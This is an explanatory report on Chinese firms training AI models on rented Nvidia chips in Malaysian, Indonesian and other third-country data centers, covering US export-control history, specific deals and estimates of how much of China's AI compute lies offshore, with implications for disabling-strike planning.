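# Chinese AI Compute in Third-Country Data Centers and What It Means for Strike Options

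## What is offshore AI compute, and why do Chinese firms use it?

Offshore compute means AI chips outside China that provide computing power to firms headquartered in China. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train AI models in Southeast Asian data centers on Nvidia chips owned by non-Chinese companies. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice described it to the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times ran in 2025 as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

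The practice developed in response to American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most advanced AI chips, but until November 2026 it did little in practice to restrict who may rent them. Lawyers and trade officials have therefore mostly treated offshore compute as a gap in the controls. It also matters militarily. A rival that feared China's progress in AI might consider a disabling strike, meaning an attack by weapons or cyber means to stop or delay China's most advanced AI development. A strike confined to China would leave the chips in Malaysia or Singapore running. To reach them, the attacker would have to act on the territory of a host state, the country where the data center stands, which is not the opponent and may be on good terms with the attacker. The importance of that problem depends first on how much of China's computing power is abroad.

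### Training, inference and the unit of account

Developers train an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot by feeding it very large amounts of data while an optimization algorithm checks its outputs and adjusts the model to improve them. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Inference is the later stage, when the trained model answers a user's request.

A model that a firm trains in Malaysia does not have to stay there, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, lets anyone download versions of its Qwen models. The chips, however, stay where the operator (the company that owns or runs the data center or its servers) has installed them.

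Both stages run on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of these chips, joined by fast connections into a cluster that works on a single job. A firm could therefore have many chips and still lack frontier-usable compute, which means the right kind of chips in large enough clusters to train the most advanced models.

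To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. US regulators use a related measure called total processing performance (TPP). They calculate it by multiplying a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, by two and then by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). The National Law Review (2026) published approximate TPP scores for current hardware, and the last column below shows each score divided by the H100's.

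| Hardware | Approximate TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 164 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 246 |

The conversion is rough because TPP is based on manufacturers' claimed peak speeds and leaves out memory. The H200, for example, gets the same score as the H100 although its memory is larger and faster. The conversion is good enough for comparing national totals but less useful for judging what a particular cluster can do.

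### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

The owner of an AI chip can sell its computing power without handing over the chip, so a chip in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company and be used throughout its life for jobs from Beijing. With most goods, there is little reason to distinguish between location, ownership and use. A machine tool in a Chinese factory, for example, usually belongs to the factory and is used by it.

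Remote access links the last two. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. The customer sends code and data over a network and receives the results, which include the model's weights after a training run. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the legal puzzle, in which the chip is lawfully installed abroad and never moves, yet a customer in a restricted country logs in and benefits from it.

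Export law has traditionally focused on the goods and their buyer. A military planner would care about where a chip is, because that determines whose territory an attack would hit, and who uses it, because that determines whose AI program would suffer. Ownership also matters, though less directly, because the servers may belong to a local company or to one from a third country whose government would have its own complaint about losing them.

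Renting offshore compute is easy to confuse with owning it through a subsidiary or with diverting chips. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy chips and install them in a country such as Malaysia. This is still offshore compute, but it has a Chinese owner, and US law treats the purchase much more harshly than a rental. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips from their declared destination to a forbidden one. Chips smuggled from Malaysia into China are no longer offshore, even if the shipping papers still list Malaysia, so for strike planning they count as part of China's domestic compute.

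### The controls, from October 2022 to October 2026

The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its chip rules generally cover Macau and all the countries under a US arms embargo, of which China is by far the most important for AI. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China, along with items for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarizes the package.

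- October 2023: with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November of that year, the agency extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever in the world they take delivery. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the ban by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. As Mondaq (2025) sets out, buyers in 18 allied countries could have had unlimited chips, unless their headquarters were in an embargoed country. China and the other embargoed countries stayed shut out. Everyone else, Southeast Asia included, would have shared a default allocation of 790 million TPP per country, which comes to about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

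- April 2025: the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China.

- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would later rescind it. Compliance would have begun on 15 May. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" US rules, which made it less attractive to fit out a foreign data center with Chinese hardware instead.

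- January 2026: BIS opened a narrow path for sales to China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications to export the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. The conditions include testing by an independent US laboratory, screening of remote users, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume of the same product that goes to customers in the United States.

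- May 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters requirement of 2023 still applied to Chinese firms' sites outside China.

BIS had to issue its May 2026 guidance because of a drafting accident. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the section of the regulations that also held the new worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing the scheme, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. For almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the best American chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia,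 though NTD could not establish how many. Some of today's offshore compute may therefore be Chinese-owned, but there is better evidence that Chinese firms rent it.

After the licensing change of January 2026, a Chinese company that wanted to own H200s had a better chance of getting a license for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia, because BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered firms' sites outside China. Newer chips such as the B200 stayed out of reach in both places, since the case-by-case path covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. A Chinese developer that wanted a cluster of B200s and had no prospect of a license would have had to rent one.

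### Why renting stayed open

BIS settled its position on rented computing long before anyone was training large AI models. In 2009 a company asked whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, covered cloud providers. BIS replied that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* adds that, under the 2009 opinion, BIS did not regard the provider as the exporter even when a customer used the rented machines to create controlled technology and then downloaded it. An operator whose Chinese customer trained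 a model and downloaded the weights in China could cite the same reasoning.

The 2023 headquarters requirement did not clearly change this. It applied to chips exported to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review notes that BIS did not state that a chip was "for" such an entity when the entity only rented time on it. If a Malaysian operator bought the servers, the official recipient was Malaysian, and with the Diffusion Rule unenforced, exports to Malaysia faced no effective license requirement based on destination.

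In most of the Middle East, by contrast, exporters needed a license to ship AI chips. These licenses usually barred companies headquartered in China from both physical and virtual access to the chips, according to a May 2025 summary on Mondaq. BIS could therefore use license conditions to restrict renting there, but exports to Southeast Asia generally did not require a license. This probably helps explain why Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose so quickly among importers of AI chips, although diversion may also have contributed. Even so, the Financial Times found that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East too.

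BIS tried to discourage the trade in a policy statement issued alongside its May 2025 announcement. It warned that supplying chips to a data center could violate the rules if the supplier knew that the center would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training risked being added to the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Lawyers writing on Mondaq considered training for Chinese customers a red flag that called for further checks under this policy, but not a violation in itself. An operator could still serve an ordinary commercial customer after making those checks.

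Congress considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power over access through the cloud, but the bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. BIS lobbied for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that it did so because it thought it needed the new power. BIS now maintains that the 2023 requirement already covered chips for a data center whose exclusive or primary user, with more than half of the total compute, was a Chinese company renting remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. A Singapore operator told the Financial Times in 2025 that the business was "all legally compliant". He was describing the law as BIS then applied it, which is enough to explain why customers came.

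Chinese firms use offshore compute mainly to get better hardware. Most Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's advanced chips for training, and the Financial Times' sources saw a steady increase in offshore training after the H20 restrictions of April 2025. That timing is consistent with the controls having pushed the work abroad, though the evidence is a few people's impressions rather than a count of chips. Alibaba and ByteDance also sell cloud services outside China and use data centers in Southeast Asia to serve those customers. A cluster there with a Chinese tenant may therefore be training the tenant's next model or answering customers' queries.

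Some work still stays in China. Chinese companies are barred from sending private data out of the country, so customizing a model on a Chinese client's own records has to be done there. For inference, developers increasingly use domestic chips. According to the same report, DeepSeek, the maker of some of China's best-known low-cost models, trained domestically on a large stock of Nvidia chips that it had built up before the bans, and was working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. DeepSeek was the exception among the leading developers in 2025, as most of the others that could rent Nvidia chips abroad had good reason to do so.

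On 19 November 2026, BIS's remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), began requiring a license for large-scale compute rental to Chinese firms.

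## How does a Chinese firm train a model on chips in another country?

To train a model abroad, a Chinese firm leases servers from a local owner, moves its training data onto them, runs the job over a network and copies the finished model home. By then the hardware has usually passed from the chip maker to a server assembler and then to the local owner. Legal title, physical control and knowledge of the end user are often split among different companies. The table shows the usual arrangement, pieced together from a handful of deals that journalists have traced, so individual contracts will differ.

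| Stage | Legal title | Physical control | Knowledge of the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia, until it sells the chips | Nvidia and its manufacturers | Nvidia vets the cloud company but may not know that company's customers |
| Server assembler | The assembler, until it sells the servers | The assembler and its shippers | Varies; one assembler found the Chinese customer itself |
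| Local owner | The owner, sometimes with a lender's claim on the servers | The owner, often inside a landlord's building | The owner knows its own customer; the landlord may not |
| Lease to the Chinese tenant | Still the local owner | Still the owner and landlord; the tenant directs the jobs remotely | The owner, the tenant and often the owner's lenders |
| Return of the model | The tenant normally keeps the model; the chips stay with their owner | The tenant, once it has a copy in China | The tenant |

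### From Nvidia to a Shanghai start-up

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the deal, and Tom's Hardware reported the Journal's findings in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

Nvidia first sold the chips to Aivres, a server assembler in California. Assemblers mount AI chips in racks with processors, memory, cooling and cabling. Aivres then sold 32 finished racks, each with 72 chips, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. The racks total roughly 5,250 H100-equivalents, which is small by the standards of the leading American developers. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024. If that is right, more than a year may have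 passed before the servers were in place at Indosat's Jakarta site in October 2025.

Indosat went ahead with buying the racks after Aivres found a tenant, INF Tech, and INF Tech signed a contract. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations. Aivres, the assembler, and Indosat, the local owner, therefore both knew who would be using the chips. It is less clear what Nvidia knew about INF Tech. Nvidia said that its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments, which describes a check on Aivres and Indosat.

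PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that export lawyers told the Journal the arrangement complied with US rules. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List. INF Tech said that it does no research with military applications, and Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that foreign customers face the same regulation whether they are American or Chinese. The servers went to Jakarta, not to China as PC Gamer mistakenly says, and INF Tech rents them there, which does not involve diversion.

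Indosat soon planned to buy far more hardware. By August 2026 it was seeking about $2 billion in loans to buy advanced chips for its operations in Indonesia, according to Bloomberg's *Indosat seeks US$2 billion loan for chip financing in Indonesia*. Bloomberg did not say which customers the chips were for.

Aivres used to trade as Inspur Systems. Court filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* describe it as an indirect subsidiary of a company in the wider Inspur group, a Chinese maker of servers. The United States put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023 but has not listed Aivres. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* examined thousands of shipment records and found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between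 April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The Jakarta racks would be less than 2 percent of the total. Much of the equipment went to companies that serve Alibaba and ByteDance, but the records cannot show how those companies divided the computing power among their customers.

Nvidia probably knows more about Chinese demand than such records show. In November 2025 it began classifying revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address. IBTimes UK reports that the change revealed another $7.9 billion in 2024 billings to customers headquartered in China. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places.

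### The owner, the landlord and the lender

A local company holds title largely because a Chinese firm's own subsidiary would need a US license to buy the chips. Sometimes, though, the tenant has a financial claim on hardware that it does not own. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* found that an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore had also provided financing to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment as collateral. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, Alibaba's side could presumably have claimed the servers. (The United States put Megaspeed and Speedmatrix on the Entity List in November 2026, during an investigation into suspected diversion.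 Renting computing power to Alibaba was a separate matter.)

YTL described its role as providing space, power, cooling and connectivity. This is colocation, in which a customer installs its own servers in someone else's building. The landlord doesn't own the chips but controls everything they need to run, and it may know only the company that signed for the space. YTL called reports that its data centers had helped to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Read narrowly, that denial is consistent with a YTL tenant having rented computing power to Alibaba, since a rental transfers no chips.

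Lenders have a stronger reason to ask who the end user is, because the rent repays the loan. A June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Mint republished, describes a small example in which Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia, the same order as in Jakarta.

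Banks later did the same thing on a larger scale. Loans to data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have grown from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, by Bloomberg's count in NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. Bankers could name the Chinese customer behind several of these loans. A $372 million loan to Digital Halo was for a Malaysian data center whose customers include Alibaba, and a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud was for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use. The public and a chip maker several contracts away may not know who the end user is, but somebody in the chain nearly always does.

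### Sixty hard drives

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese developer that the Journal did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard servers did at the time, the firm was renting about 2,400 chips.

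The engineers had started preparing in China more than eight weeks earlier. They optimized the data sets and adjusted the training program before leaving, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was out of the country. In Malaysia they loaded the data onto the rented servers to build the model. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (weights).

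The company had used the same data center before, in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The servers, their owner and their actual user stayed the same, but an auditor from Nvidia or a vendor would now find the Malaysian entity's name on the contract.

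The data center's operator knew that its customer was Chinese and helped make that harder for its suppliers to see. The engineers had packed all their drives in one piece of luggage in 2024, but in 2025 they split them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

The Journal relied on people involved in the trips and on a corporate registry document for the Kuala Lumpur entity. The document is solid evidence for the change of entity, but the rest of the account is hard to check because the developer is unnamed. Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

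### Why the data flew and the model need not

The engineers carried drives because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, which would take about 7.4 days to send at a sustained 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At 100 megabits per second, it would take about 74 days, which fits the engineers' estimate.

A trained model is much smaller than its training data. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte if the developer stores each parameter in one byte. That is 8 trillion bits, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 2.2 hours. The last column below also gives the transfer time at 100 megabits per second, and the final row uses 500 gigabytes for the "several hundred" that the engineers brought home.

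| What moves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian training data | 80 terabytes | 7.4 days | 74 days |
| Trillion-parameter model, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| Trillion-parameter model, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Results of the Malaysian run | about 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |

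Flying 80 terabytes out in a day matches a sustained network speed of 7.4 gigabits per second, not counting the time to fill and empty the drives. A large company with its own international network links could plausibly send the data that fast without using a plane. Not all training data starts out in China. Text and images from the public web can go straight to a server in Malaysia, so the delay mostly affects developers that need a large private collection.

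Once a training run is over, the weights can be in China the same day. If a rival destroyed the servers after that, China would lose the capacity to train the next model but keep the one just finished. A run in progress is more vulnerable to a strike. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies from which they can resume an interrupted run. Checkpoints also record the internal state of the training program, so they are larger than the finished model. At a common figure of 12 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take a little over a day to send to China at 1 gigabit per second. A firm that sent checkpoints home throughout a run would lose days of work rather than months, but it would still need another cluster of similar size to resume the run.

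### What the tenant cannot do from China

China's ban on exporting private data probably affects a company like INF Tech more than most, since banks and hospitals hold much of the data that makes a model useful in finance or health. INF Tech could train a general model in Jakarta on data it is allowed to export, then adapt the model to a client's records in China, which would take far fewer chips than the original training.

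Distance also makes it harder to correct a run that is going badly. Engineers can send new code abroad in seconds, but replacing a large part of an 80-terabyte data set requires another flight or long transfer, while the firm may be paying for idle servers. The eight weeks of preparation in 2025 were meant to avoid this. Companies with staff nearer the chips have less of a problem. ByteDance, for example, has a sizable AI team in Singapore.

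The tenant has the least control over the building. It depends on the operator for electricity, cooling and network connections, and for replacing failed parts, which is often necessary in large clusters. It also depends on contracts it may not have signed. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities after US authorities began investigating Megaspeed. DayOne, a Singaporean data center company that had rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to Speedmatrix, told its lenders in late November that it would end the relationship within 90 days, as Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports. A Chinese company renting chips from Speedmatrix in that building would probably have had no agreement with DayOne, and so no say in the decision.

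### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

The largest plan reported in detail is ByteDance's with Aolani Cloud. Investors including the Singaporean venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. Aolani has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. On 12 March 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies were working on a much larger deployment there of about 500 Blackwell systems, with about 36,000 B200 chips in total, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion.

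The 36,000 chips in Malaysia come to about 82,000 H100-equivalents. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would by default have limited all of Malaysia to about 50,000. ByteDance was also in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. It wanted the Malaysian chips for AI research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad, so it is believable that some of the chips would serve customers, and not all of them should be counted as training capacity.

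Aivres was to supply the servers, and Aolani was to own and operate them. Aolani told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them, which would make ByteDance only a tenant. At the time, Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware and proposing to buy about 25 times as much, apparently for one main customer. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* noted that it was unclear who was funding the expansion, although someone had reportedly made the initial payments.

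Aolani kept announcing larger chip totals through the autumn. In a press release of 21 September, Aolani (2026) said it expected to deploy 22,000 newer Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027 under an agreement with Nvidia, for a total of more than 48,000. The agreement included revenue sharing and credit support. This suggests that Nvidia would take a share of the rental income, which would have given it a strong reason to know who the tenants were. The release did not mention ByteDance or give the number of the 48,000 chips already running, so it is hard to tell how much of the March plan it covered. Chips split between two countries would also be of limited use for a single training run, which normally needs them close together.

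On 19 October Aolani announced letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, to begin operating in the second half of 2027. According to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026), this would have brought its planned capacity in the country to as much as 580 megawatts, up from about 80 committed in 2026. The letters were weak commitments, and they covered space and power in other companies' buildings. Aolani would still have had to find the chips and the money to buy them.

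Four weeks later the financing stalled. Aolani had recently begun inviting banks into a $480 million loan, arranged by the Singaporean bank DBS, to buy Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia. On 16 November the United States announced its remote access rule, along with a license requirement for chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* reported that work on the loan then stopped. Bankers at five lenders said they had discussed withdrawing or declining to join because they feared the deal would violate the rule, and some were calling the loan dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners so that the project could comply and go ahead.

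Reports from later that month differ on the state of the deal. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, reports that some bankers who had agreed to finance the project had halted about $500 million of credit, and that ByteDance might drop the deal. Bloomberg's account in NDTV more cautiously describes several banks as "reassessing" the loan. The evidence as of early December 2026 supports the claim that the loan was frozen, but not that either company had canceled the deal.

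At the price implied by the March plan, $480 million would pay for about 6,900 chips, less than a fifth of the 36,000. The loan's collapse would therefore greatly reduce ByteDance's future capacity but would not affect anything already installed, including the H100 servers it had been renting since February 2025. Whether ByteDance could keep using those servers now depended partly on licensing. None of the reports establishes how many Blackwell chips Aolani had running by November, so any estimate of China's offshore compute should treat the 36,000 as planned chips.

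## How much of China's AI compute is abroad, and in which countries?

About a fifth of the AI compute that Chinese firms use is probably outside China, and the share is closer to a third for frontier-usable compute. Estimates from autumn 2026 put the offshore total at 1.0 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Most of the offshore compute that researchers can locate is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

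There appears to be no official count of the AI chips that Chinese firms use abroad. BIS was still mapping the rentals in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Cloud providers may know how much they rent to Chinese firms, but King knew of none that shares the figure with the public or the US government (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Researchers therefore work from chip makers' accounts, press reports about individual deals and guesses about how much compute Chinese AI services need.

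### Counting chips and counting workloads

In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published two estimates that its analysts made separately. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China could have obtained through each channel and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

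Legal purchases of foreign chips made up about 460,000 of these. This is the most reliable figure, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much about their Chinese sales. Zakaria put smuggled chips at about 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. Remote access accounted for about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the total. That leaves roughly 900,000 for chips made by Chinese companies. Zakaria mainly attributed the wide range to remote access and smuggling, so the figure for offshore compute is among the least reliable.

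In a companion article with the same main title, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated China's total stock of AI chips from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business services, video recommendations, surveillance and other inference would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Deployed chips are busy only part of the time, so Corvino divided by 55 percent and got about 431,000. Training added about 128,000, which Corvino estimated from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of China's total stock is in use at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit or not yet fully online. Dividing the combined 559,000 by 20 percent gives a total stock of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

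The two totals are nearly identical, but this is weaker support than it looks. Corvino thought that anywhere from 10 to 30 percent of the stock could plausibly be at work. The same workloads imply a stock of 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. The method also can't show where the chips are, since a chatbot needs as much computing in Johor as in Shanghai.

In May 2026, King estimated the rented compute alone at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million, then subtracted what American frontier developers use, which left 11 million. Further deductions brought this to 9 million. This is the most that Chinese firms could in theory have rented,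 and King thought they were renting far less. The lower limit comes from reported Chinese rentals, and King thought the true figure was close to it if those reports were accurate.

### The estimates of autumn 2026

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reportedly estimated in October 2026 that Chinese firms had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds. It expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million in foreign clouds. These figures call for some caution because they come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language summary of a South China Morning Post story about the institute's study. By these estimates, the offshore share would rise from 22 percent in 2026 to 32 percent at the end of 2027, and foreign clouds would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents added in between,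 or 43 percent.

ChinaTalk replaced its April figures with a new model in November 2026, after BIS announced the remote access rule. It now estimates that China rents roughly a fifth of its compute through remote access. ChinaTalk counts compute as frontier-usable only if it is in a cluster of more than 2,000 chips. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta would just qualify. The rented share of frontier-usable compute is higher, at a third, or the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

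In April, ChinaTalk doubted that the remote chips were much use for large training runs, because of the signal delay between China and the data center. A reader disputed this in a comment and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader was almost certainly right about the delay, since only the chips within a cluster have to exchange results quickly. By November, ChinaTalk was counting rented clusters as usable for frontier AI.

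| Estimate | Method | China's total (million H100-equivalents) | Offshore part (million) | Offshore share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips by channel | 2.8 (range 1.8–4.8) | about 1.0 | over a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Workloads | 2.8 | not separated | none given |
| King, May 2026 | Reported rentals; all rentable chips | not estimated | 0.67–9, probably near the low end | none given |
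| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Chips by channel | 4.6 | 1.0 | 22 percent |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | Chips by channel | 8.8 | 2.8 | 32 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Revised model | about 6 (implied) | about 1.2 | a fifth; a third of frontier-usable compute |

The implied total of 6 million assumes that nearly all rented compute is frontier-usable. If so, the amount of compute abroad barely changed between ChinaTalk's two estimates, while the total more than doubled. Some of that growth is real, but ChinaTalk also changed its model, so the drop in the offshore share from over a third to a fifth is not evidence that Chinese firms moved work back to China.

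Estimates of China's offshore compute are closer together than estimates of the total. From May onward, the central figures lie between 0.67 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, although the researchers probably relied on many of the same press reports and much of the same data. ChinaTalk also calculates that data centers in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If Chinese firms were already renting a million in April and took most of what opened after that, they should have had well over 1.2 million, the highest central estimate, by November. Either the April figure was too high or some of the new capacity is used by other customers.

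In *Recursive Self-Denial*, of 2 December 2026, the American research firm Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to licenses for H200 sales to China, would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This implies that these three channels would otherwise supply roughly half of China's compute that year. As a rough check, the 32 percent remote share in the Institute for Progress forecast would fit within that half.

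### What goes into each total

Smuggled chips raise the domestic total and lower the offshore share. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms use abroad. It is about 200,000 higher than ChinaTalk's central figure, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled more of Nvidia's newest chips.

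If the offshore pool in ChinaTalk's April count is held at 1 million, the offshore share would be 33 percent under Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, 38 percent under its low estimate, and 25 percent under its high one. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

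The total also depends on which chips count as AI hardware. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 for use in AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. These cards, normally bought for gaming and design, fall just under the export limits. Including them makes the domestic stock larger and the offshore share smaller.

H100-equivalents also understate how well some of the chips in China run models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the restrictions of April 2025, and Zakaria counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That is reasonable for training, but the H20 may outperform the H100 at answering users' requests because it has more fast memory. The offshore share of China's capacity to run models is therefore probably lower than these estimates suggest.

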